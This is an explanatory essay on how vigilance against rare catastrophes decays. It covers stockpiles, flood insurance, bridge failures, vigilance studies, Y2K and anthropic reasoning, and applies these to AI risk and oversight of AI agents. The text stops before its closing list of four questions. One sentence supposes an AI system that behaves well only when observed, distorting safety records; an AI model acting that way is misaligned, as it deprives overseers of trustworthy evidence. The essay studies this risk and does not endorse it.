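# Complacency and cycles of panic and neglect in managing catastrophic risks, including AI

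## What is the cycle of panic and neglect, and why would it matter for AI?

People, organisations and governments tend to take precautions against a disaster just after a scare, and to let them lapse after a few years without incident. Public health officials call this the cycle of panic and neglect. California's stock of emergency medical supplies is a clear example.

In 2006, when it seemed that bird flu might become a human pandemic, Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger ordered California to prepare. The state bought three 200-bed mobile hospitals for $18.3 million, according to California Healthline's *State Officials Seek Ways To Cut Costs Associated With Mobile Hospitals*. The accompanying stockpile held 50 million N95 masks (which filter out airborne particles), 2,400 ventilators and 21,000 patient beds, according to the news site CalMatters (2020). The bird flu pandemic never came, and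 no disaster in the next few years required the mobile hospitals. A recession left the state short of money, and in 2011 Governor Jerry Brown ended the programme. When covid-19 arrived, the state released 21 million N95 masks, some of them past their expiry date, as KFF Health News' *As California Taps Pandemic Stockpile for Bird Flu, Officials Keep Close Eye* recounts. The state then resumed spending, and the emergency stockpile grew from about two basketball courts before covid to 52 football fields. By November 2024 it was down to about twelve and a half football fields, and the state was trimming its budget again.

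People who work on epidemics have used the phrase "cycle of panic and neglect" for years. Jim Yong Kim, then president of the World Bank, called for an end to the cycle in a World Bank (2017) press release. Devex's *Pandemic response a cycle of 'panic and neglect,' says World Bank president* reported that he had also told a conference in Oxford that the cycle happens every time, and that support for the bank's new pandemic fund had shrunk to two donors. Victor Dzau, president of the National Academy of Medicine, described the same pattern in 2026, during another Ebola outbreak. Kim and Dzau both campaigned for more spending on preparedness, so their agreement is weaker evidence of the cycle than the budgets themselves.

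The cycle of panic and neglect is a surge of money and attention after a scare, followed by a decline before anyone has dealt with the risk. Spending should fall once a danger has gone, so a decline is neglect only if the risk remains. Vigilance, the sustained effort to detect and correct dangers, rises and falls over the cycle. It includes attention, staff, money, rules and the will to enforce them. Complacency is a fall in precaution greater than the evidence of reduced risk justifies, so a budget cut alone is not enough to diagnose it.

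A near miss is an event that could have become a disaster but did not, either by chance or because a safeguard worked. The two cases look much the same to outsiders, but only the second gives them some reason to trust the safeguard. A near miss can therefore set off a surge of precaution or help end one, depending on how people interpret it.

### Where vigilance fails

Someone whose job is to watch for a rare event will probably watch less closely after a thousand uneventful shifts, without deciding to.

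An organisation's standards can also slip, so that staff accept more risk or disrepair before they stop work. This can happen even when everyone is alert and conscientious, as it did at NASA in the years before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*.

Preparedness can also fail because of a government's priorities, even if nobody has forgotten the last disaster. Abhas Jha of the World Bank writes that disaster planners call this NIMTOF, for "not in my term of office". A politician who pays for a stockpile bears the cost at once, while the benefit, if there ever is one, probably goes to a successor. In California, officials may have remembered bird flu, but a recession and a $26 billion deficit forced the cut, according to *Lance Williams details California's loss of COVID-19 medical supplies*, a Center for Public Integrity item on the reporters who investigated the lost stockpile. Still,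 the upkeep money that Brown took from the mobile hospitals came to $1.7 million, about 1/15,000 of the deficit.

We separate these levels because their failures need different fixes. A vivid reminder of the danger may make a tired operator more attentive, but it does very little when a finance ministry knows about the danger and cuts funding anyway. Failures at higher levels also affect the levels below. In 2020, a careful nurse could do nothing about a warehouse of expired masks. Sometimes one level can make up for another's failure. Since 2020, California law has required hospitals to hold their own three-month supply of protective equipment, so a cut in the state's stockpile now does less harm than it did in 2011.

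These patterns apply fairly directly to AI. A user can approve an AI system's actions without reading them, a developer can loosen the tests models must pass before release, and a legislature can turn to other issues.

### Why the length of time matters

A small yearly risk adds up, and it adds up faster than most people expect. Let p be the chance of a catastrophe in any one year. The chance of getting through that year is 1 − p. If p stays the same and each year is independent of the others, the chance of getting through T years in a row is (1 − p)^T. The chance of at least one catastrophe in T years is whatever remains:

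1 − (1 − p)^T

If the annual chance of a catastrophe, p, is 1% and the period, T, is 50 years, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39.5%. The US Geological Survey's *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row* uses the same calculation for householders. A "100-year flood" has a 1% chance of happening in any given year, so a house on land that it would cover has a 26% chance of flooding at least once during a 30-year mortgage.

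| Chance per year | 10 years | 30 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 26.0% | 39.5% | 63.4% |
| 2% | 18.3% | 45.5% | 63.6% | 86.7% |

A precaution that cuts the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.1% lowers the chance over fifty years from 39.5% to 4.9%, but only if people keep it up for all fifty years. Even at 1% a year, there is about a 60% chance that fifty years pass without a catastrophe, so most people living with a danger of that size would not see it happen in that time.

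The formula holds only if p stays constant, which it rarely does. USGS warns that new paving, dams and shifts in climate can make what was once a 100-year flood more or less common. Declining vigilance would raise p, and better safeguards would lower it.

A more basic problem with applying this calculation to AI is that nobody has measured p. USGS runs more than 7,500 river gauges and works from records of each year's highest flow, yet its estimate for one Missouri river leaves more than two feet of uncertainty about the height of the 100-year flood. No such record exists for AI catastrophes, so the 1% here is an illustration, not a forecast.

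### Does the danger from AI end?

How much of this arithmetic applies to AI depends on T, and people who worry about AI disagree about T. Some expect an acute AI risk period, when advanced AI could cause an irreversible catastrophe. They expect this period to end, for instance because researchers find a lasting technical solution. Others think people will have to manage the danger for as long as powerful AI systems exist.

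The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2017) gave an early and unusually explicit version of the view that the acute risk period ends. In its plan, a careful project would build an AGI (AI with broad abilities at or above the human level) that was aligned, meaning that it reliably did what its makers intended, and no more capable than the job required. The project would use this AGI to develop some technology that ends the acute risk period. Humanity would then have a "stable period" in which to think about its long-run future without a deadline. By the time of a later strategy update (MIRI, 2024), the institute was putting its effort into an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI, though it still wrote of ending the acute risk period. This change matters here because a halt lasts only as long as governments enforce it, whereas a technology might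 keep working after the public loses interest.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, also describes a dangerous period that can end. He calls the arrival of powerful AI a "rite of passage" and thinks humanity's odds of surviving it are good if people act decisively and carefully. The forum post *Avoiding perpetual risk from TAI* (transformative AI) is less hopeful. It agrees that the period of acute risk has to end if things are to go well, but argues that ending it would take a regime for controlling the technology that is exclusive, benevolent, stable and successful at alignment. Those are demanding requirements for any institution, and the cycle of panic and neglect casts particular doubt on whether such a regime could be stable.

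The fullest case for expecting no end to the danger is in a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025). They argue that commercial and strategic pressure will eventually put AI systems in positions from which a malfunction could cost humans control. Even if researchers solved misalignment, which is one source of malfunction, there would still be ordinary malfunctions, which engineers tend to discover only afterwards. In a harmless early example, a user asked a language model what a rare string of letters meant, and it explained the word "distribute" instead. Every change in a system, its permissions or its surroundings creates a new chance of failure, so Stix and colleagues conclude that society would have to hold the danger in "perennial suspension". This is the formula above with deployments in place of years. The argument is theoretical,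 though. It traces branches on a diagram without giving them probabilities, and much depends on how often a malfunction could grow into a catastrophe.

The physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument in *ASI existential risk*. He argues that the fundamental danger is the sheer power that superintelligent AI would confer, along with lower barriers to making dangerous technologies. An AI that faithfully obeys its user does nothing to remove either.

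Both optimists and pessimists about AI risk can see safety as ongoing work. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. One guest, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, since it would require the most complex software ever written to run without bugs for a hundred years or more. Another, Yann LeCun, one of the founders of modern machine learning, thinks that people overstate the catastrophic risks. But he too describes safety as ongoing, a cat-and-mouse game in which each new attack meets a countermeasure, as happens with spam and spam filters. The comparison works for frequent threats like spam, which arrives every day and gives nobody the chance to forget about it, but it would fit a rare catastrophe much less well.

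Yampolskiy's standard may be stricter than necessary, because surviving for a long period does not require zero risk. To keep the total risk over fifty years below 1%, the yearly risk has to stay below about 0.02%, or one in 5,000, which is demanding but not impossible.

The cycle does more damage if the danger has no end. California's 2006 preparations lasted about five years, which would have been enough for a threat that also lasted five years. If the acute period of AI risk lasts a decade, one or two bursts of alarm might be enough to get the world through it, provided people spend the money on something durable. If the risk has no end date, people have to stay vigilant through every recession and change of government, and eventually the work falls to staff who were born after the scare. They would also have to keep reducing the risk, because with any fixed yearly chance of catastrophe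 above zero, the total chance approaches 100% over time.

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad illustrates why it matters how long a danger lasts. Someone who faces a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend, with a long life to follow, has strong reason to put great effort into surviving the weekend, and has a 64% chance of surviving even without help. If the same daily risk lasted a year, the chance of survival would be almost zero. Thorstad uses the example to question the "time of perils" hypothesis, that existential risk is high now and will soon fall very low. If new technology makes the present dangerous, he argues, later technology could well be worse. He sets aside the possibility that AI itself will end the danger, so his objection does not apply to MIRI's original plan.

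Some readers reject indefinite management as a goal. In a comment on the post *Reframing AI safety as a neverending institutional challenge*, one of them argued that without a technical solution to alignment, more and more people would get hold of a profitable recipe for making systems that do not care whether humans live. Institutions would then face a danger that grew every year. But a technical solution may be necessary and still leave many risks to guard against.

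Believing that the period of acute risk will end does not make complacency safe either. Someone has to judge when it is over, and declaring it over too early could be the most damaging mistake possible.

### When relaxing is reasonable

Some declines in precaution are correct. California cut a third of its funding for protective equipment in the round of cuts before November 2024, after deciding that it needed no more covid-related purchases. It still held 101 million masks, 26 million above its own 90-day guideline. That is hard to call complacency, at least for masks. The 2011 cut looks different, because nothing had happened to make a pandemic less likely. Even so, it may be fairer to call that cut a hard choice made with no money than complacency, although the masks expired whichever description is right.

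A surge of concern can be out of proportion, and the decline that follows is then a correction. Amodei, who takes the danger from AI very seriously, thinks that some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent when worry about it peaked in 2023 and 2024, and that they made a backlash inevitable. By early 2026, he wrote, "the pendulum has swung" and the opportunities of AI were driving many political decisions, even though real danger had come considerably closer. If LeCun is right about the risks, much of that swing was a return to good sense. Amodei allows that the sceptics may be right, and in the same essay he asked for limited rules while people find out whether the evidence supports stronger ones.

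## How quickly do people forget a danger that does not recur?

Households in the United States decide every year whether to pay for flood insurance, so their purchases are an unusually good measure of how long a scare lasts. Gallagher (2014), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, found that purchases jump after a flood and return to their earlier level within about nine years.

Gallagher, an economist, tracked flood insurance purchases in communities across 2,704 counties from 1990 to 2007, a period with 643 floods bad enough for a presidential disaster declaration. The year in which a flood hits a town is close to random, even though some towns are more likely to flood than others, so he could treat the change in purchases afterwards as an effect of the flood. Policies per person were 8% higher in the year of the flood than in the year before, and 9% higher a year later, so a town with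 100 policies gained about nine. The increase then shrank steadily, and after nine years he could no longer distinguish it from zero. The pattern repeated when another flood hit the same town.

A new flood should have told residents little they couldn't already learn, since most towns had decades of flood records and the law entitles new owners to a copy of the flood map. Insurance purchases rose as much after low-cost floods as after high-cost ones. They also rose in towns that stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded town, by about a third as much. This increase did not depend on whether the two places had similar flood histories.

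Gallagher compared this pattern with what a learner who remembers everything would do. After t years with S floods, such a learner puts the yearly chance of a flood at

(S + α) / (t + α + β)

where α and β stand for whatever the learner believed at the start. Leave those two out for simplicity, and suppose a town has had five floods in 50 years. The estimate is 10%, and one more flood the next year raises it to 6/51, or just under 12%. Now take a learner who forgets, and who gives each year 0.8 times the weight of the year after it (0.8 is only an illustration). However long the record, it counts for about five years of evidence. One flood lifts this learner's estimate from 10% to 28%, and five quiet years bring it back below 10%. Gallagher found that perfect memory predicts too small a jump and too slow a decline, and that discounting old floods fits better.

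Insurance is an imperfect measure of fear because price and lender rules also affect who buys it, but these probably don't explain the jump. The government sets premiums nationally and does not raise them for a house that has flooded. Borrowers with federally backed loans on new buildings in the flood plain are supposed to have insurance, but enforcement is weak, and Gallagher calculates that 97% of policyholders buy by choice. Some people who drop their insurance may be making a reasonable choice rather than showing complacency, since most homeowners pay 30–40% more than their expected damage. The prevailing view among economists, however, is that too few people insure.

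*What Drives Households to Buy Flood Insurance?* (2014) found the same brief rise in Georgia between 1978 and 2010, and only a weak response to price. But it drew on the same federal programme, so it is not a fully independent check.

### Forgetting or moving away

Gallagher's figures are totals by community, so he could not tell whether a household had let its policy lapse or had sold the house to someone who never bought one. The number of policies in a town can therefore fall as residents move, even if none of them forgets the danger.

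His evidence on this is mixed. In towns with growing populations, purchases fell back quickly after a flood, while in shrinking towns they stayed close to the higher level. Turnover would produce this pattern, since growing towns have more newcomers. But he found no significant difference between counties with high and low rates of arrival.

He also built a model in which nobody forgets, but people know only about floods that happened while they lived in the county. With the average migration rate of 5.5% a year, this model could also match the rise and fall in purchases. At that rate, if the people who leave are typical residents, about 40% of the population nine years after a flood would have arrived since it happened. That turnover alone would not return purchases to their old level. In the model, residents who saw the flood also become less worried as years without another one add to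 their short experience of the county.

### The generation after the flood

Choosing where to build a village is a longer commitment than renewing an insurance policy. In *How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?*, Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka (2019) studied 1,293 Czech towns and villages and seven extreme floods on the Vltava river between 1118 and 1845. They measured how high each settlement stood above the nearest watercourse, then compared settlements founded in the 25 years before a flood with those founded in the first 25 years after it and in the 25 years after that.

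In the first generation after a flood, people founded settlements on higher ground. The next generation founded them at about the same height as people had before the flood. The researchers think that caution depends on living witnesses, and that a flood recorded only in chronicles no longer changes what people do.

Fanta and colleagues observed where people settled, not what they remembered, so the pattern in settlement heights is clearer than the reason for it. They acknowledge that founders may have known the danger well and accepted it because they needed water every day. Settlements moved uphill more in the comparison area, the rest of the Czech lands, than in the Vltava basin, because they had stood much lower there before the floods. Overall, the two areas did not differ significantly. The researchers think this is because many of the floods struck both, which is plausible, but it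 leaves the study without a clean comparison.

A second test compared the share of new settlements inside the zone that a 100-year flood would cover, before and after floods. The share did not differ significantly, but only 252 settlements had usable data. There is also some evidence that people learned over centuries, since in the Vltava basin the settlements founded after later floods stood higher than those founded after earlier ones. The figure of 25 years is partly a product of the method, because the researchers sorted settlements into 25-year blocks. Caution that lasted 15 or 35 years could look much the same.

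Three researchers at Czech University of Life Sciences Prague cite a modern parallel from *The Economist*. After Hurricane Betsy struck New Orleans in 1965, Louisiana's governor vowed that nothing like it would happen in his state again. Hurricane Katrina came forty years later. The gap is consistent with people forgetting the danger, but one city's experience is not enough to establish whether forgetting was to blame.

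### Bridges thirty years apart

A 1977 study of structural accidents by Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker suggested that engineers remember danger no better than villagers do, even though they write down their methods and train their successors. According to Brady's *The 30 year failure cycle*, Sibly and Walker examined 143 accidents and picked out a run of famous bridge collapses: the Dee in 1847, the Tay in 1879, Quebec in 1907, Tacoma Narrows in 1940, and two box-girder bridges around 1970. The gaps are 32, 28, 33 and about 30 years.

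In each case, engineers had used a type of bridge successfully for years and kept extending it, until an effect that hardly mattered in the smaller, early bridges became decisive in the larger ones. Suspension bridges are the clearest example. In the 1850s John Roebling, who later designed the Brooklyn Bridge, knew that wind had wrecked earlier suspension bridges, so he stiffened his decks with trusses and added diagonal stays. This worked so well that by the 1900s designers hardly thought about wind-driven motion, and they gradually left the stiffening out. The deck at Tacoma Narrows weighed less than 6,000 pounds per foot, compared with 31,000 for the George Washington Bridge. The bridge fell in a 42-mile-per-hour wind, and its replacement had stiffening trusses.

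Sibly and Walker speculated that thirty years is long enough for a communication gap to open between one generation of engineers and the next. The young engineers inherit a method that works but not the reasons for its limits. This failure differs from the one on the Vltava because the engineers at Tacoma had lost track of what the old precautions were for, even if they remembered that bridges can fall down.

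The explanation that engineers lose sight of the reasons behind a design is more convincing than the interval. The interval is based on five dates chosen from 143 accidents, a very small sample, and Sibly and Walker themselves offered the timing only as a point for discussion. Bridges also fail for reasons unrelated to forgotten theory. Engineers Ireland's *Why do bridges fail* shows almost twice as many US failures in 1993, the year of the great Mississippi and Missouri floods, as in any other year.

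The thirty-year pattern has faced one real test. Henry Petroski, an engineer and historian at Duke University, had predicted a major failure around 2000, most likely of a cable-stayed bridge. None came. He argued in *American Scientist* (2004) that two new footbridges fulfilled the prediction, the Passerelle Solferino in Paris and the Millennium Bridge in London, which swayed so badly that both had to close soon after opening. They fit the mechanism, because designers had ignored the sideways push of people walking. But neither bridge fell, and a prediction is hard to prove wrong if a swaying footbridge is enough to fulfill it. When a road bridge in Minneapolis collapsed in 2007, Petroski told *Discover* magazine that it "might still be in the range". He later excluded it, because the cause was undersized steel plates. Robert Scanlan of Johns Hopkins University rejected the thirty-year theory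 outright, according to *Engineering Dreams into Disaster*, a history of the Tay Bridge. The next test is due around 2030.

### Watching for something that rarely comes

Attention to a danger can lapse within a single shift, long before anyone forgets the danger. During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators searching for German submarines missed more of them the longer they kept watch, despite good training and strong reasons to stay alert. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

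Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved round a blank dial in equal steps, one per second, and report when it skipped a step. It did this twelve times in twenty minutes. Accuracy fell by about 10% after half an hour and then drifted lower over the rest of a two-hour session, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Academies volume. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement, where "vigilance" means only keeping watch. Later experiments found that most of the loss comes within 20 to 35 minutes.

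Shalev recounts in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* that a half-hour break restored performance completely. A telephone message urging people to try harder also improved it sharply. But when Mackworth warned people in advance to expect a danger period with more signals, it made no difference.

Researchers still disagree about whether observers become worse at telling a signal from the background or only more reluctant to report anything doubtful. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, reviewed some 75 years of this work and concluded that no single explanation accounts for the decline. Growing reluctance is common, the evidence for worse perception is disputed, and sometimes people just stop looking. One explanation for the reluctance is that observers expect too many signals at first, then report fewer to match the number that arrive. If so, part of the decline is accurate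 learning that signals are rare. Klein and Feltmate also warn that laboratory tasks often differ greatly from the jobs that inspired them.

Airport screeners and radiologists have an advantage over radar operators because the image stays in front of them until they choose to move on. They still miss rare things, a problem known as the low-prevalence effect. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search displays for a target. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared half the time and 30% when they appeared 1% of the time.

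Specialists also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes research by Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe in which experts missed 30% of cancers in ordinary clinical work, where only a few women in every thousand have one, but 12% of the same cancers in a test where cancers were common. *The ultra-rare-item effect*, by Mitroff and Biggs, studied even rarer targets, using millions of searches by people playing a game about illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

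*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes three likely causes of the effect. When targets are rare, people stop searching sooner, they demand more evidence before calling something a target, and their eyes are less drawn to a target's features. The effect has been hard to reduce, although planting known targets among the real ones helps somewhat.

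Making a danger rarer is still worthwhile. At Wolfe's rates, people searching 1,000 images would miss 35 targets if there were 500, and three if there were 10. But each remaining target is about four times as likely to be missed, which matters a great deal if one miss is enough to cause a catastrophe. A person who approves an AI agent's actions all day has a similar task, though none of these experiments tested that task.

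### Learning the odds from experience

People sometimes exaggerate small risks and sometimes ignore them, as the American Economic Association (2016) notes in a summary of Gallagher's work. Which they do depends partly on how they learned the odds. In 2004 Ralph Hertwig and colleagues compared people who read a description of the odds with people who learned them by sampling outcomes, which psychologists call making decisions from experience. Those who read the odds tended to give rare outcomes too much weight, while those who sampled tended to give them too little.

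Arithmetic explains much of this. Suppose something happens 5% of the time and each person sees 20 outcomes. People will see it once on average, but 36% will never see it, 38% will see it once, and 26% will see it more than once. People who see it less often than average should therefore outnumber those who see it more often, even if everyone remembers perfectly.

The same arithmetic can produce panic. Someone who has seen the event three times in 20 has good reason, from personal experience, to think it happens 15% of the time. Long experience only partly corrects these errors. About three-quarters of people who spend 30 years on a 100-year flood plain never see it flood. Reminding them of their own past would not help, because they have not forgotten anything.

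### Different remedies for different losses

Tired observers improve within minutes when they take a break, are interrupted, or get feedback on what they missed. Mackworth's experiment suggests that explaining the danger more thoroughly beforehand helps much less.

For households that lose interest over several years, Gallagher suggests insurance contracts that last several years or renew automatically, so that coverage bought soon after a flood continues after the fear has faded. This would also lock in some overreactions, since people in towns that had not flooded bought more insurance whether or not the distant flood was relevant to them.

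When people who remember a danger leave, giving newcomers information about it may not be enough. American house buyers already get flood maps, and Gallagher still found that flood insurance take-up rose after a flood and then fell. None of these studies measured staff turnover inside an organisation, so we can only guess how quickly a safety team loses its caution as its members leave. If a fifth of an office's staff leave each year, and everyone is equally likely to go, about a third of the original members would remain after five years.

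Precautions need to keep working after the generation that witnessed a disaster has died. Fanta and colleagues recommend reminders at least about once a generation, along with accurate maps of flood zones for planners. A planning rule can keep houses off a flood plain even if nobody in the planning office has ever seen it flooded. But the bridge collapses suggest recording the reason for a precaution too, because a designer who doesn't know what a stiffening truss is for may well remove it to save weight.

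## When is a long period without disaster evidence of safety?

Even someone with a perfect memory should worry a little less after each year without a disaster. How much less depends on the number of quiet years and on what else the person knows. For rare dangers, a few quiet decades should lower the estimated risk only slightly.

### How much quiet years should count

Surgeons face this problem when a new operation has gone well every time so far. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend a shortcut that statisticians call the rule of three. If something has not happened in n attempts, 3/n is a reasonable upper limit on its probability. The rule works for years as well as for operations. If the yearly risk p is constant, the chance of n quiet years is (1 − p)^n, and the limit is the p at which that chance falls to 5%:

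(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The approximation is good once n is above 30. After 50 years without a disaster, the limit is about 6% a year, and lowering it to 0.1% would take 3,000 years without one.

The 6% is a ceiling, not an estimate. For an estimate, people often use a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. He treated every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the start. After n quiet years, each value gets a weight of (1 − p)^n, and the average value of p, integrating from 0 to 1, is

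∫ p(1 − p)^n dp / ∫ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 2)

After 50 years without a disaster, the estimated chance of one in the next year is 1/52, or 1.9%. Gallagher's formula for a learner who remembers every flood gives the same result when there have been no floods and α and β are both set to 1.

Laplace's starting point is strange for rare disasters because it puts the chance of a disaster in the first year at 50%. Setting α and β to ½, another common choice for assuming as little as possible, gives about 1% after the same 50 years. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such "noninformative" starting beliefs can give conflicting advice, and recommends including in them whatever people already know.

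Suppose, then, that experts disagree about whether the yearly risk is 0.1% or 2%, and that both figures seem equally likely to be right. The chance of 20 quiet years is 98% if the risk is 0.1% and 67% if it is 2%. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the risk is 2% becomes

0.67 / (0.67 + 0.98) ≈ 0.41

Twenty years without a disaster have lowered it only from 50% to 41%. Lowering it to 5% would take about 153 years.

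| Quiet years | 95% ceiling | Laplace's estimate | Probability that the risk is 2%, not 0.1% | Average of 2% and 0.1%, weighted by probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 50% | 50% | 1.05% |
| 20 | 14% | 4.5% | 41% | 0.87% |
| 50 | 6% | 1.9% | 28% | 0.63% |
| 100 | 3% | 1.0% | 13% | 0.34% |

The weighted average in the last column falls by about a sixth over the first 20 years. If spending on a precaution should be proportional to the risk, those years justify cutting it by about a sixth, and cutting it by half would be complacent.

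Quiet years are much stronger evidence against forecasts of high risk. If the annual risk were either 0.1% or 20%, 20 quiet years would lower the probability of the higher figure from 50% to about 1%. In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) complains that warnings of a digital catastrophe have followed the same failed pattern for thirty years. His latest example is an *Axios* report that AI companies expect a major catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack, within six to twelve months. That forecast is specific enough to test. If no such attack has happened by October 2027, the people who made the forecast should lower their estimates a lot.

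### When the danger has changed

This arithmetic assumes that the danger stays the same. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that, since Anthropic introduced its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, AI systems have found software flaws faster than companies and governments can fix them. The number of flaws disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025.

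A company that has gone twenty years without a serious break-in has mostly learned how well it holds up against human intruders. Its record against intruders with the new tools is only months long. Even three years without a serious break-in would only rule out a yearly risk above about 63%. Lawson's thirty years are therefore good evidence against the old warnings but much weaker evidence against the new ones.

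### When precautions caused the quiet

A quiet period with precautions in place is evidence about the risk that remains with them. It is poor evidence about what would happen without them. This leads to the prevention paradox, in which a successful precaution makes the danger look like a false alarm. (Some people call it the preparedness paradox, because epidemiologists also use the first name for something else.)

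The year-2000 computer bug, or Y2K, is the standard example, and people still disagree about what it shows. Early programmers saved scarce storage by writing years with two digits, so many systems could read 2000 as 1900. The United States spent an estimated $100 billion on the problem, according to *Y2K Aftermath* (Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, 2000). When 2000 came, there were hundreds of reported faults but no serious disruption.

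Many of the people who did the Y2K repairs think the repairs worked. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) describes faults that companies found by testing. When Chrysler set the clocks at one plant forward to 31 December 1999, the security system stopped letting anyone in or out. Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that about 83 used dates, of which 4%, or about three, had faults. Kraft considered every controller critical, since a fault could leave food undercooked, but someone who thought the danger was small would also expect about that many faults. Thomas had led Deloitte's international Y2K services, so he was well informed but hardly neutral.

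*The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) argues that most of the money spent preparing for Y2K was wasted. John Quiggin, an economist, had been a public sceptic before 2000, so he too had a stake in the argument. His best evidence is Italy, where the official Y2K body first met in February 1999 and repairs covered only critical systems. Italy had no serious trouble, and neither did most of the small businesses and schools that had done nothing to prepare. He thinks the right policy for all but a few critical systems was to "fix on failure", or repair things as they broke.

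The Senate committee suggested, among other explanations for the few Y2K failures abroad, that countries that started late could have learned from the early ones and may have repaired more in the last two months of 1999 than outsiders realised. Quiggin replies that these lessons would not have helped much if engineers really had to check every device, and that if they did help, Australia could also have waited and learned from others.

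Quiggin also made a good argument about Y2K from a quiet period. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, and the consultancy Gartner expected 35% of Y2K failures to occur in 1999. No critical system failed that year, so Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was zero. That was slightly too confident. By the rule of three, a year with no failures is compatible with an expected number of up to three, which would imply about six in 2000. Even six critical failures would have been far short of the collapse that some people predicted.

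Equipment checks gave the computer scientist Ross Anderson evidence about the millennium bug before 2000 arrived. In 1996 he had been worried enough for the bug to influence his purchase of a secluded house with a well and a wood-fired stove, and in 1998 he put the chance of serious national disruption in Britain at about 5%. Cambridge University's departments and colleges then checked their equipment. Three weeks before the new year, Anderson (1999) reported in *The Millennium Bug* that some equipment needed patches or replacement, but no bug found so far would have seriously affected the university's operations, even if everyone had ignored it until January.

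Both readings are probably right about different systems. Waiting to see what failed was safe for an office's microwave oven but not for a bank's accounts. Total spending may still have been far too high, though it is hard to say by how much. Quiggin's *Y2K*, written 25 years after the event, found that hardly anyone had changed their mind and that nobody had carried out a serious evaluation.

### When failures stay hidden

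January 2000 was also a little less calm than it looked. Thirty-two countries, including Britain, Canada and Germany, reported no incidents on the international Y2K centre's website, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries. Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the Senate committee, thought many people abroad were simply embarrassed, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*.

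If only one failure in four comes to light, 50 years without a known failure provide about as much evidence of safety as 12 or 13 years with full reporting. The 95% upper confidence limit on the annual probability of failure rises from 6% to about 23%. Underreporting matters even though nobody could hide a catastrophe, because people often judge how close one is from smaller failures, which are easier to hide. An AI system that behaved well only when observed would distort the record in the same way. Near misses should provide some of the missing evidence, although organisations often misread them.

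### Would anyone be left to notice?

Some philosophers and scientists think that survival distorts the historical record, because nobody can look back on a catastrophe that killed everyone. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people who rely on past frequencies will therefore underestimate the risk of such catastrophes.

In a model by Ćirković and colleagues, a catastrophe such as a supervolcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Among 1,000 planets like Earth, an eruption would strike 500, and people would survive on 50 of those. People would also live on the 500 planets that had no eruption, so only 50 of the 550 inhabited planets, or one in eleven, would have an eruption in their past. The true risk is therefore 5.5 times the frequency that survivors see. This ratio grows without limit as the chance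 of survival approaches zero, so Ćirković and colleagues put no trust in historical estimates for events that would certainly kill everyone.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that this reasoning answers the wrong question. People who already know the risk can use the 5.5 to judge how few eruptions to expect in their past. Jack, the Earthling in Thomas's example, instead knows how many eruptions there have been and wants to work out the risk.

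Suppose Jack finds one eruption in eleven periods and wonders whether the risk per period is 50% or one in eleven. Given that humanity survived, a record of only one eruption is about four times as likely if the risk is 50%, which is the effect Ćirković and colleagues describe. But surviving all eleven periods is about 280 times as likely if the risk is one in eleven. Together, the evidence favours the lower risk by about 72 to 1. The chance of surviving an eruption, Q, cancels out of that combined ratio, so Jack can estimate the risk from the observed frequency, just as he would for a coin.

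Thomas also imagines Jill, a Martian who has watched Earth from safety and would have seen any eruption that wiped out humanity. She and Jack have the same evidence about eruptions, so they should reach the same estimate. Jack could not have seen a fatal eruption, but that makes no difference, because his estimate should depend only on the evidence he has.

The reply depends on a disputed question about how to reason when the number of observers is itself a matter of chance. Thomas acknowledges this but thinks we should not have to settle it before reasoning about chances in the ordinary way. An earlier attempt to avoid the supposed bias gained little. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) used the late formation of the Earth to put an upper limit on the rate of catastrophes that would sterilise a planet. Thomas calculates that the simple method gives a tighter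 limit at the same 95% confidence, one per 4.5 billion years instead of one per 2.5 billion.

If Thomas is right, people who worry about AI cannot dismiss decades without disaster by saying that nobody would be here if disaster had struck. Those decades are evidence of safety, but only as strong as the arithmetic above allows. Ordinary survivorship bias is still a problem for anyone who chooses to study only survivors. For example, an investigator who judges an industry's habits by visiting companies still in business will miss the companies that failed because of those habits.

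### A test for relaxing

A quiet period justifies cutting a precaution if the people responsible can give good answers to four questions.

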